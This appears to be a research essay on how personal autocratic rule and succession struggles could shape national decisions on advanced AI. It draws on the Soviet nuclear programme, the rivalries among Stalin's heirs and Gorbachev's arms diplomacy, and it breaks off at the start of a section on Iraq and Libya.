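# How personal autocratic rule and leadership succession shape national decisions on advanced AI

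## Personal rule, succession and why they could matter for technology

Personalist rule is a form of autocracy in which one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and no institution can restrain or remove that leader. Political scientists have mainly studied how it affects decisions about war and nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone has directly tested how it affects decisions about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, so the research on war and weapons can only suggest an answer.

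Xi Jinping, who is 73, leads China's party, state and armed forces, so he presumably has the final say on the country's largest decisions about AI too. He is almost certain to get a fourth term at next year's party congress, according to CNA's *China's Communist Party elite hold key talks on governance* (2026), and he has named no heir. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief, for suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) gave no details. Some observers had thought Chen a likely successor. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, suspects that this was Chen's greatest liability, which is a reasonable guess about the motive for the investigation. If Xi fell seriously ill next year, few people even inside the leadership could say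 with confidence who would take charge of the country's AI policy.

### What counts as personalist rule

In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, a junta or a ruling family can check or replace the leader. A personalist ruler also depends on an elite of senior officials, officers and relatives to stay in power, but the ruler can remove them at will, and they have no institution through which to act together.

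The political scientist Barbara Geddes sorts dictatorships into military, single-party, monarchical and personalist regimes. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* gives Vietnam and Cuba as the closest present-day examples of rule by a party elite, Myanmar as a military dictatorship, and Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as absolute monarchies. Regimes in the same category can differ a good deal. Geddes and colleagues (2014) point out in *Military Rule* that a military regime can be run by a single strongman or by a junta that represents the officer corps. Way and Weeks (2012) observe in *Making it Personal* that a hereditary ruler may resemble either a personalist dictator or the head of a ruling party, and that some ruling families strongly constrain the monarch.

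Personalist rulers have to work to stay unchecked, and much of that work is coup-proofing. They weaken or divide the armed forces through purges, rival units or loyalty appointments so that the military cannot overthrow them. Way and Weeks describe the usual tools, including overlapping secret police and paramilitary forces, sudden reorganisations of whole institutions, and high office for relatives. Haile Selassie of Ethiopia preferred to promote obscure people who had no following of their own. Some rulers also involve insiders in the regime's atrocities, so those insiders have nowhere to defect to.

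To measure personal rule, Way and Weeks built an index from eight yes-or-no questions about the leader's own power, using data that Geddes had collected for 1946 to 1999. The table applies these questions to Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which Brookings' *The rise of personalist rule* lists among the classic examples. The answers are based on the general historical record of the 1990s, not on Geddes's own data.

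| Question | Iraq under Saddam | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's personal favour? | Relatives and trusted cronies held the key posts | Yes |
| Is the politburo, or its equivalent, a rubber stamp? | The Revolutionary Command Council approved what Saddam had decided | Yes |
| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Saddam's son Qusay supervised the main security service | Yes |
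| Does the leader choose most members of the politburo-equivalent? | Saddam did | Yes |
| Does the first leader's successor, or the heir apparent, come from the same family, clan, tribe or minority group? | Saddam succeeded a kinsman, Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr | Yes |
| Has the leader overturned the military hierarchy or created personally loyal forces? | Saddam built up the Special Republican Guard alongside the army | Yes |
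| Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other groups? | Saddam executed officers after suspected plots | Yes |
| If the leader came from the military, has the officer corps lost its say in most decisions? | Saddam rose through the Ba'ath party | Does not apply |

The answer for Iraq is yes on every question that applies. The answers for the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev would be quite different, because his colleagues in the party leadership removed him from office in 1964, which a rubber-stamp politburo cannot do.

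Way and Weeks count Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s. Geddes puts Stalin and Mao under single-party rule because she classifies regimes by their overall structure. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties went on governing through much the same offices after the two men died. Way and Weeks look at how much power the current leader holds, which can change while the party's formal structure stays the same.

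Personal rule does not necessarily make a state weak, which matters for technology. Way and Weeks distinguish it from neo-patrimonialism, in which patronage weakens the bureaucracy. Their example is the Soviet Union, which Stalin dominated but which still had a highly developed administration.

Sources disagree about how to classify China today. Weeks generally classes China after 1976 as a regime in which civilian elites can check the leader, according to a roundtable on her later book in ISSF, a forum for international security research. Science Norway lists China with Russia, Belarus and North Korea as personalist. Part of the disagreement arises because the raw answers behind the index stop in 1999, well before Xi took over, so researchers who want to score China under Xi have to answer the eight questions afresh. Personalist regimes grew from 23 per cent of all dictatorships in 1988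 to 40 per cent by the mid-2010s, according to a count by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright cited in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*.

### How personal rule could change policy

The most obvious way personal rule could affect technology is through weak constraints on the ruler. A ruler whom nobody can overrule can spend heavily on a project that other officials think wasteful, and can continue it under sanctions. Way and Weeks cite North Korea, which paid for its nuclear programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved. The same freedom lets a ruler stop a project. Muammar Gaddafi could abandon Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 without winning over a parliament or a politburo. Weak constraints therefore widen the range of what a country might do, and the ruler's own wishes determine what it does.

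Those wishes usually begin with staying in power. Way and Weeks distinguish the security of the state from the security of the regime, and argue that personalist rulers give regime security especially heavy weight. Similarly, Chiozza and Goemans trace decisions to fight to how likely leaders think they are to lose office and what they expect would happen to them if they did. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, found that regimes at greater risk of a coup start disputes abroad to divert attention from trouble at home. This tendency weakens as rulers do more to prevent coups, perhaps because those measures divide the army and make it less effective abroad.

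A ruler who has weakened the army to prevent a coup still needs protection from foreign enemies. Way and Weeks argue that nuclear weapons can provide it with less risk to the ruler, because they give new power to scientists, who are less able than generals to mount a coup. In their basic model, personalist regimes start nuclear weapons programmes at about two and a half times the yearly rate of other regimes. AI might appeal to such rulers for a related reason, as a source of surveillance and firepower that needs fewer people to obey orders, but nobody has measured whether rulers see it that way. The analogy is also imperfect, because engineers who ran the AI behind a country's security forces would hold some of the power that the ruler had kept from the generals.

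Subordinates who fear a ruler may hide bad news, so that the ruler makes decisions based on false reports. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, told Science Norway that Vladimir Putin expected an easy victory in Ukraine after inaccurate reports from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and other agencies. Nyrup also cited Mao's campaign against sparrows, which Mao blamed for eating grain. Several hundred million people went out to kill the birds, insects multiplied without them, and the harvest suffered during a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people.

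Coup-proofing makes the problem worse. Way and Weeks note that Saddam restricted communication even between senior officers, which made planning and basic training almost impossible. But false reports reach other kinds of dictators as well. Augusto Pinochet, who led a military dictatorship in Chile, believed he was popular, called a referendum on his rule in 1988 and lost it. The difference between personal rule and other dictatorships is probably one of degree. For AI, the worry would be that a ruler asks an official whether a new system is reliable, or whether the country is ahead of its rivals, and the official knows which answer the ruler wants to hear.

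### Which autocracies start conflicts

The basic evidence that constraints on leaders matter comes from *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012). Weeks sorted autocracies by whether an elite can hold the leader to account and whether civilians or military officers run the regime. She calls a civilian regime with a powerful elite a "machine" and a military one a "junta". Where a single leader dominates, she calls a civilian regime a "boss" and a military one a "strongman".

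Weeks used data on pairs of countries, with each pair entered twice so that either country could be the initiator. The outcome is whether one country began a militarised dispute with the other, which can range from a threat of force to war. Using pairs let her account for the strategic setting, since a country with hostile neighbours may fight more often whatever its politics. She expected juntas to be belligerent, because officers learn to treat force as a routine option and to be wary of diplomacy, and she expected civilian elites to be more sceptical of war. She argued that bosses and strongmen face no effective audience, and that the climb to personal power favours people who are readier to use force.

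Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, so the absence of elections does not by itself make a state aggressive. *Checks and Balances*, a textbook chapter that re-analyses Weeks's data, reports that, before any adjustment, bosses and strongmen start disputes most often, democracies are among the least likely to, and juntas and machines fall in between. The size of the gap between machines and democracies therefore seems to depend on what else the analyst takes into account, while the high rate for personalist regimes appears even in the raw data.

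The chapter's further test gives the theory less support. It adds an estimate of each leader's willingness to use force and examines in which regimes a more willing leader leads to more disputes. Willingness made little or no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes. It made a large difference in boss regimes, as Weeks would expect, but also in machines, where the elite is supposed to hold the leader back. The chapter analyses individual countries rather than pairs, and it concedes that a design closer to Weeks's might give a different result. The two findings may also be compatible. Weeks measured how often each type of regime starts disputes, while the chapter measured how much the leader's own inclination matters within each type. A party elite could keep disputes rare on average and still fail to stop a determined leader.

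The conflict studies should be most useful for understanding AI decisions that a ruler can make in a single act, much like starting a dispute. Examples are fielding a weapon or signing an agreement. The studies should be least useful for understanding whether a research programme succeeds, because building advanced AI takes years of work by companies and engineers, and a ruler can't make them competent by order.

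### The succession problem

A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, a difficulty the political scientist John Herz wrote about in 1952 as the "crown prince problem". But without a named heir, the ruler's death or weakness can set off a struggle for power.

Once a ruler names an heir, ambitious officials must please both, but they have more to gain from supporting the heir, who should be around for longer. The heir gathers followers, perhaps including some in the army. Because the ruler can still dismiss the heir, the heir has a reason to take power quickly. The ruler can foresee this and has a reason to remove the heir first. In Yang's Chinese examples, Mao eliminated two chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng Xiaoping discarded Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang before settling on Jiang.

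A ruler who names no heir avoids creating a rival, but officials cannot tell whose favour will matter in five years, and every faction has to prepare for a bid by the others. Rumours that the ruler is ill increase the danger, because officials have little reason to trust a dying ruler's promises of future reward. The sons of the Qing dynasty's Kangxi emperor fought bitterly over the succession during his lifetime. His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, tried to avoid both problems by choosing an heir in secret and having the name revealed only at his own death. Secrecy protects the heir from the ruler's suspicion and the ruler from the heir's followers, but the elite must trust a choice they have not seen.

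Institutionalised autocracies have better ways to manage succession. Juntas often rotate the leadership or set term limits, and parties promote partly by seniority, so that a successor owes the post to a procedure. Hereditary succession falls in between, because a son is usually young enough to wait and insiders may prefer him to a fight among themselves.

Rulers have good reason to fear their own circle. Milan Svolik's 2009 research, cited by Way and Weeks, found that most dictators lose power to regime insiders or their own security forces, not to mass protest. What happens after a ruler's exit depends on the type of regime. Carl Henrik Knutsen of the University of Oslo told Science Norway that when a personalist dictator dies or is removed, the chance that the whole regime collapses is above 50 per cent. That figure combines natural deaths in office with overthrows, which are often attacks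 on the regime itself, so the risk after a natural death could be much lower. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright add that the collapse tends to lead to a new dictatorship or a failed state, and seldom to a democracy.

A technical programme that takes decades, or a promise to another government, has to survive a change of ruler. The succession problem can also do damage while the ruler is alive, if purges of possible heirs remove the people who know how to run things. Both points are inferences from politics in general. Orderly handovers do occur, and Deng even chose his successor's successor, Hu Jintao.

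### Leaders and risk

Two rulers with equal power may use it quite differently, partly because they differ in how readily they accept a chance of disaster for a chance of great gain. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, investigates where this attitude comes from by comparing the life histories of more than two thousand national leaders since the late nineteenth century with the conflicts they went on to start. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts, so combat itself seems to teach some caution. Former rebels also tended to be readier to use force.

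It is less clear whether personalist systems select leaders who take risks. Weeks thinks they do, and Way and Weeks cite psychological portraits of tyrants that describe intense narcissism and a habit of treating the state's achievements as the ruler's own. These portraits are diagnoses made from a distance, often of people already notorious for taking risks. *Checks and Balances* gives more mixed evidence. Strongmen and junta leaders tend to be very willing to use force, but bosses vary widely and tend towards the low end, which suggests that a military background may matter more than personal power. The biographical research also measures only willingness to use force, and a leader who is cautious about war may still take large risks on a new technology, or the reverse.

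### Three decisions about AI

Personal rule and succession could affect national decisions about how hard to pursue advanced AI, how far to put it into the armed forces, and whether to join safety agreements. The military decision includes whether to keep human control, the rule that a person, not a machine, makes decisions to use force. Safety agreements are commitments between states, binding or not, that limit AI or its military use, or set up warning and inspection.

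Personal rule can push decisions on advanced AI in different directions. Weak constraints on a ruler should make it easier to launch a crash programme or sign an agreement, and easier still to break one. Fear of a coup might make a ruler welcome machines that cannot conspire, or distrust any system that acts without the ruler's approval. The ruler's difficulty in getting accurate information should do the most harm where failures are easy to hide, as they may be in a weapon that has never been used in combat.

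Each of these effects could have a more ordinary explanation. A country may invest in AI because it fears its neighbours, is rich or has the engineers, and democracies in the same position may well do the same. The cleanest comparison would be a country whose ruler changes while its enemies, wealth and scientists stay the same. The Soviet Union came close to this when Stalin died in March 1953.

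## The Soviet Union: Stalin's bomb and the successions that followed

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, the Soviet Union had tested three atomic bombs and was five months from testing its first hydrogen bomb. In early 1945 the project had probably employed about a thousand people. Most of the project's later growth followed from a decision Stalin made in August 1945, so the bomb is an unusually clear example of how one ruler's attention can speed up a technology. His death, with no agreed heir, tested both the programme and Soviet diplomacy about it.

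### From a laboratory to a crash programme

Soviet physicists became interested in nuclear weapons without any prompting from Stalin. They had built a strong school in Leningrad between the wars, and in 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in an unpublished paper that about 10 kilograms of the right material would be enough for a bomb. The German invasion that June stopped most of the work. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that a Soviet spy in London passed on a British report in October 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. Churchill and Roosevelt acted on the report's findings, but Moscow did nothing. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good. The problem here was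 a habitually suspicious police chief's distrust of accurate intelligence, whereas personal rule is usually thought to hide bad news from the ruler.

Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Progress was slow, and on 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". Even in May 1945, with Germany beaten, the two men asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

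Stalin knew about the American bomb before Hiroshima and had already signed papers expanding his own project, but Holloway thinks the city's destruction still came as a political shock. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive), which made a research project the state's first priority. The order created a Special Committee of nine under Beria, with Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa as its only leading physicists. The committee had its own staff and bank account, and it decided how much money, labour and material the state planners had to provide. No other organisation could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. Matters that needed a government decision went straight to Stalin.

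Stalin received Kurchatov on 25 January 1946. Kurchatov (1946) recorded in *Notes on the discussion* that Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap ways. Stalin added that several thousand people could live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The war had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens and left much of European Russia in ruins. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 looked for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants.

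The scientists still missed their deadlines. Kurchatov had first promised bombs for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin they would be late. Engineers shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the uranium enrichment plant produced no weapons-grade material until 1951. The first test, on 29 August 1949, was well behind the Soviet schedule but still early enough to surprise the Americans. Stalin could supply labour and money by decree, but trained people took longer. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, counts only about 140 physicists working on nuclear problems at the end of 1945. By 1950 the new faculties were turning out 1,200 specialists for the project.

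Chernyshev, whose review celebrates the achievement, doubts that an earlier decision would have helped much, because the country had no uranium. That is a serious objection to the claim that Stalin's attention explains the project's pace. But Holloway points out that nobody had prospected for uranium properly, and that geologists found enough once it became a priority, so earlier neglect caused some of the shortage. However, the Soviet Union could not have mined the rich German deposits before it occupied the territory.

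The American threat is a stronger rival explanation. The United States had used the bomb and, by Chernyshev's count, owned 235 of them in 1949. Democratic Britain also decided to build one, so almost any Soviet leadership would probably have wanted one too. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a US Air Force Academy report, credits strong pre-war physics and central planning's power to concentrate resources. Personal rule may explain the project's scale and cost better than the decision to build a bomb. A more collective leadership might have hesitated longer before taking so much from a population short of food and housing.

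The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Soviet physicists recommended it in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act on the proposal until President Truman announced the American programme at the end of January 1950. Stalin signed the decrees within about a month. The pace of Soviet work depended on Stalin's attention, and American actions twice determined when he gave it.

Beria seems to have known that frightened scientists might tell him what he wanted to hear. Holloway recounts that Beria asked a physicist holding a piece of plutonium how anyone could be sure it was plutonium. After the 1949 test he asked a Soviet observer of the 1946 American explosions whether this one had looked the same. He could also compare his scientists' work with stolen American documents, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Few rulers can check their experts so well. The test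 also gave a clear result, because a bomb either explodes or fails to. A ruler would learn much less from a staged test of an AI system, which can succeed in a demonstration and still fail in a war.

### Three sciences under one ruler

Stalin's attention could also destroy a scientific field. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics, taught that crops could pass on changes caused by their environment, and promised better harvests within a few years. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most eminent geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the report himself. Universities and institutes then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and stopped teaching genetics.

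Physics came close to a similar purge. Some philosophers and physicists attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning at odds with Marxist materialism, and officials planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn these theories. They called it off at the last moment. According to a second-hand account, Beria had asked Kurchatov whether the theories were idealist, and Kurchatov had replied that without them there would be no bomb. The timing fits, since the first test was five months away, but the story rests on memory. Khariton told another story, also from memory, about Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory. Altshuler had openly defended genetics against Lysenko, which would have ended a geneticist's career, and a party group came to investigate. Beria asked Khariton whether the laboratory needed Altshuler, Khariton said it did, and Beria left Altshuler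 alone.

The Soviet Union needed grain as badly as it needed plutonium, so usefulness alone does not explain the difference. Errors in farming were easier to hide, because harvests vary with the weather and local officials who feared blame could report success for whatever method the leadership favoured. Stalin's death did not save genetics. Khrushchev, who eventually won the struggle to succeed him, liked Lysenko's practical promises and protected him until losing power in 1964.

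Soviet treatment of cybernetics, the early science of computing and control, was milder. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. From 1950 Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked it as a false science with which capitalists hoped to replace troublesome workers with machines. The historian Slava Gerovitch has argued that Stalin did not order these attacks. Writers copied the style of earlier campaigns and criticised one another's targets more and more harshly, without having read much of Wiener. The attacks continued for a time after Stalin's death, and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 still called cybernetics a reactionary pseudo-science.

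Meanwhile, the same state was building computers for its weapons designers. In 1955 three mathematicians with defence connections, Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov, defended cybernetics in the journal that had condemned it, and in 1961 the party's official programme promised to use it widely. The episode suggests that personal rule can harm a technology even when the ruler has no opinion of it, because people who don't know what the ruler thinks find it safer to join an attack than to question it. Defence work protected the machines, but for several years the attack held back wider discussion of what computers could do.

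### A computer network without a patron

Once cybernetics became respectable, its supporters wanted to use it to run the economy. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the cybernetics institute in Kiev, began planning a national computer network. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and some 20,000 local ones, so that planners could see what factories were producing and adjust their orders. Glushkov later recalled warning the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the network would be harder and more expensive than the space and atomic programmes combined.

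After Khrushchev's removal in 1964, Leonid Brezhnev led the party and Kosygin led the government. The other members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, also had to agree to large projects. The historian Benjamin Peters has described how the finance ministry and the central statistical office fought for control of the network. The Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970, with both Brezhnev and Kosygin absent. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against it, and the meeting approved a much smaller version. Ministries then built hundreds of their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

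Glushkov's proposed computer network depended on ministries handing over information that gave them their power, and no leader was prepared to force them. Beria's committee had faced no such resistance, because in 1945 Stalin had forbidden other agencies even to ask what it was doing. Collective leaderships could still pay for large technical projects, since the same men who refused Glushkov financed an enormous build-up of missiles to match the Americans. They may also have been right to refuse him, because Soviet electronics lagged and a faster flow of unreliable factory reports might not have improved planning. For advanced AI, this one case suggests, but hardly establishes, that officials who share power will agree more easily on a weapon than on a system that threatens their own ministries.

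### The heirs and the bomb

Stalin had prepared no successor, and the men around him divided his offices before they had settled who would lead. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister, and Beria took a merged interior and security ministry. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Molotov bitterly recalled that while Stalin was dying, Malenkov and Beria conferred upstairs and the others waited below until the two brought down finished drafts of the new government. Molotov was attacking Malenkov at the time and had good reason to make it look like a plot.

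The partnership lasted under four months. In June 1953 the other leaders, with Malenkov's help, had army officers arrest Beria, who had supervised the bomb project for eight years. A court condemned him, and he was shot in December. According to TIME's *The Voice of Inexperience*, the survivors knew that whoever controlled the police had power over their lives. In April 1954 they separated the security service from the interior ministry and put it under a committee whose chairman belonged to neither the party's nor the government's top body.

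None of this slowed the weapons programme. The leaders moved it into a new ministry, kept the scientists, and tested the hydrogen bomb on 12 August 1953. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb* counts three Soviet nuclear tests before Stalin's death and sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955. The programme had depended on Stalin's will in 1945, but by then it had factories, budgets and trained staff, and his heirs no longer disputed its value. A ruler's death is probably more dangerous to a project in its first years.

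Arms diplomacy was more fragile. Malenkov told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, on 8 August 1953 that it would be a crime against humanity if the easing of tension gave way to a new confrontation. Gascoigne, the British ambassador in Moscow, found the delivery impressive and thought Malenkov seemed "master in his own house" (*Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, 1953). Eighteen months later Malenkov had lost the premiership. If an experienced diplomat could watch him closely and still misjudge who held power, other governments had good reason to wonder whether Soviet promises would be kept.

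On 12 March 1954 Malenkov went further and said that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. In the same month Kurchatov and several colleagues warned the leadership in a secret memorandum that 50 to 100 hydrogen bombs could threaten all life on earth. The idea was new to the public. TIME's *Facing the Facts* noted that Soviet leaders had told their people for years that another war would destroy only capitalism. Malenkov soon retreated. At the next session of the Supreme Soviet, TIME reported, he promised only that an aggressor "would be crushed", while Khrushchev, then head of the party, predicted the collapse of the capitalist system.

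Khrushchev used the remark against Malenkov anyway. In January 1955 he told the Central Committee that he had been afraid of a summit between Malenkov and Churchill, because Malenkov might "get frightened and surrender". Molotov called the talk of a ruined civilisation a dangerous error of theory. The Committee's decree, which Khrushchev read to party members in parliament on 8 February, condemned the statement as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", arguing that it would discourage people from resisting the imperialists (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group*, 1955). The decree also blamed Malenkov for bad administration, failures in agriculture, excessive promises of consumer goods and a long friendship with Beria. With so many charges, the nuclear warning looks more like a useful way to attack Malenkov than the reason for his fall. Policy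 followed the winning faction, and CIA analysts saw a substantial rise in open defence spending and a large cut for light industry in the 1955 budget.

Khrushchev's private opinion was close to Malenkov's. When officials first briefed him on nuclear weapons in September 1953, they showed him a film, and he often recalled that he could not sleep until he concluded that nobody could use them. In 1956 he announced that war between the two systems was no longer inevitable. The succession struggle had therefore affected what the leaders could safely say about nuclear war, while their rivals looked for weakness, more than what they believed about it. A leader who worried about losing control of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human abilities, might also find it unsafe to say so during a contest for power, particularly if rivals could present caution as surrender to a foreign competitor.

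### From Malenkov's fall to the test ban

There is some evidence that rivalry among Stalin's heirs delayed talks. Churchill called publicly for a summit in May 1953, and Khrushchev admitted that the heirs did not trust their prime minister to attend one. NATO (1954) reported no Soviet softening on any matter of substance. But President Eisenhower also had little enthusiasm for a summit, and the Western allies wanted to settle West German rearmament first, so the rivalry was only part of the cause.

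Soviet diplomacy moved quickly after Malenkov's fall. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered a disarmament plan that accepted several Western positions and included an end to nuclear tests, and it signed the treaty that removed foreign troops from Austria. In July its leaders met Eisenhower in Geneva. Khrushchev went with the new prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, so neither had to be trusted alone. The rivalry had delayed these steps by perhaps two years, but its outcome helped make them possible, because Khrushchev could now offer concessions for which he had denounced Malenkov.

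Khrushchev defeated a final attempt by Malenkov, Molotov and others to remove him in June 1957, and became prime minister as well as party leader on 27 March 1958. Four days later the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. The timing suggests a link between the two events, but Moscow also had a simpler motive. Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so Moscow gave up little by stopping and embarrassed Washington. Britain and the United States suspended their own tests that autumn, and after two more Soviet explosions in early November all three countries held to the moratorium.

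The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted until Khrushchev ended it in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) describes the largest test of the series that followed, a 50-megaton explosion over the Arctic on 30 October, the day a party congress voted to remove Stalin's body from its mausoleum. Khrushchev had condemned Stalin's rule, but he could still drop an informal promise at short notice. Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, objected in person, and Khrushchev scolded him publicly.

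After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides wanted an agreement. A ban on all nuclear tests would have needed inspectors on Soviet soil to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for at least seven. He complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three only because he thought that would be enough. The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so each side could check compliance from a distance. Fear after Cuba and public anger about fallout probably did more to produce the treaty than Khrushchev's position at home, though his position may have mattered more to its contents, since he had to persuade his colleagues to accept inspections.

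Khrushchev's successors also kept the test ban treaty after the party leadership removed him in October 1964, although they accused him of bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war three times, over Suez, Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev had been a powerful leader inside an institutionalised autocracy. The treaty was a signed commitment, whereas the moratorium had rested on separate announcements that any government could withdraw, and the new leaders gave up little by honouring it. It is hard to say which of these facts mattered most to the treaty's survival.

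### Gorbachev and the case for autocratic doves

By the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership controlled some 40,000 nuclear weapons and had in service a system designed to pass on launch orders if the leaders were dead. Three elderly general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. The Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev within a day of the last death. The succession was orderly, but arms policy then changed much more than it had after 1953.

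In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Michael Goldfien (2025) asks why a dove managed to make peace. He defines hawks as leaders who favour confrontation with rivals, and doves as leaders who favour compromise. Political scientists usually think hawks are better at making peace. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders, so when a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether it is good or the leader simply likes deals. A deal proposed by a hawk is probably good, because a hawk would rather not make one. This is why people say that only Nixon could go to China.

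Goldfien replies that hawks' advantage in making peace depends on elections. A leader needs to be able to deliver peace at home, where hawks are stronger, and willing to pursue it abroad, where doves are. If voters can't remove the leader, persuading them matters little, so willingness is decisive and doves should make peace more reliably. Foreign governments should see this and prefer to negotiate with hawks from democracies and doves from autocracies.

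Goldfien's Soviet case pairs Gorbachev with Ronald Reagan, who entered office as a fierce critic of the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and surrounded himself with officials who favoured cooperation. He did not share the worry that leads dovish presidents to appoint hawks. Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, recalled that Gorbachev felt no need to explain the direction of his policy to the people. Reagan's hawkish reputation helped on the American side. Nixon urged Gorbachev in 1986 to deal with Reagan rather than wait for someone softer, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him.

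The second pair is Menachem Begin of Israel, a hardliner, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace with each other in 1978 and 1979. Egyptian security men broke up protests against Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, and when foreign ministers resigned, Sadat continued without them. Israelis could assume that if Begin was willing to give up the Sinai peninsula, there was no better choice. Goldfien classified each leader by views expressed before the peace process began, so that the outcome would not influence the classification.

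The two rivalries differed in several ways that might explain the outcome. Egypt and Israel shared a border, disputed territory, and were becoming more equal in military strength. The superpowers were far apart, and Soviet power was declining. Gorbachev answered to a party elite, while Sadat was a personalist ruler. Because peace came in both cases despite these differences, Goldfien infers that pairing a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove contributed to it.

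Two such cases can show that the mechanism is possible and that participants thought in these terms, but not how often it works. Both have the same pairing of leader types and ended in peace, so they include no autocratic hawk for comparison and no autocratic dove who failed. Goldfien describes the theory as probabilistic and suggests counting how different kinds of leader have fared across all rivalries.

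Malenkov would fit awkwardly in that count. Goldfien expects doves in party-run autocracies to suffer little for their views, because the elite are well informed about foreign affairs and need no hawk to reassure them. Yet in 1955 Khrushchev persuaded the Central Committee that Malenkov's caution showed a lack of backbone, much as a candidate might accuse a dove of weakness before an electorate. Having argued for toughness, Khrushchev then went to Geneva himself. The case does not refute the theory, since Malenkov had given a speech, not negotiated a peace, and had never been fully in charge. It does suggest that a dove has to win the succession before he can rely on that tolerance. If Goldfien is broadly right, the prospects for a safety agreement with an autocracy could change sharply when one leader replaces another.

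Economic strain is the obvious rival explanation for why Gorbachev sought peace. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, the armed forces took a very large share of output, and the price of oil, the main export, collapsed in 1986. Goldfien's choice of cases doesn't rule this out, because Egypt was under strain too. Bread price rises caused deadly riots there in January 1977, ten months before Sadat flew to Jerusalem. Strain may make a ruler want peace whatever his earlier opinions. It may also lead an elite to choose a reformer, and so be part of the reason a dove was in office at all.

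But Gorbachev was already calling for an end to the arms race on a visit to Britain in 1984, before the oil price fell. Yuri Andropov had faced much the same slow growth and military burden, yet under him Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983. Four years later Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished those missiles and let American inspectors visit Soviet bases, though his predecessors had refused or limited inspections for decades. Economic strain helps explain why Moscow wanted relief from the arms race, but it does not easily explain why the terms Moscow would accept changed so much in four years.

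## Iraq and Libya: rulers quick to start weapons programmes and slow to finish them

Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi could order a nuclear weapons programme as freely as Stalin could, but neither had a state that could carry out the order well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Stalin made the project the state's first priority. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium, the explosive material its scientists were trying to make. Libya tried for three decades and was still not close to a bomb when Gaddafi gave up in 2003.

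### Who starts a nuclear weapons programme

Until about 2012, most researchers believed that a country's form of government had little to do with whether it sought nuclear weapons. Their studies had found that democracies and autocracies did so at similar rates. Way and Weeks thought this comparison was too coarse, because it grouped personalist rulers with juntas and ruling parties whose members can object to an expensive and dangerous project.

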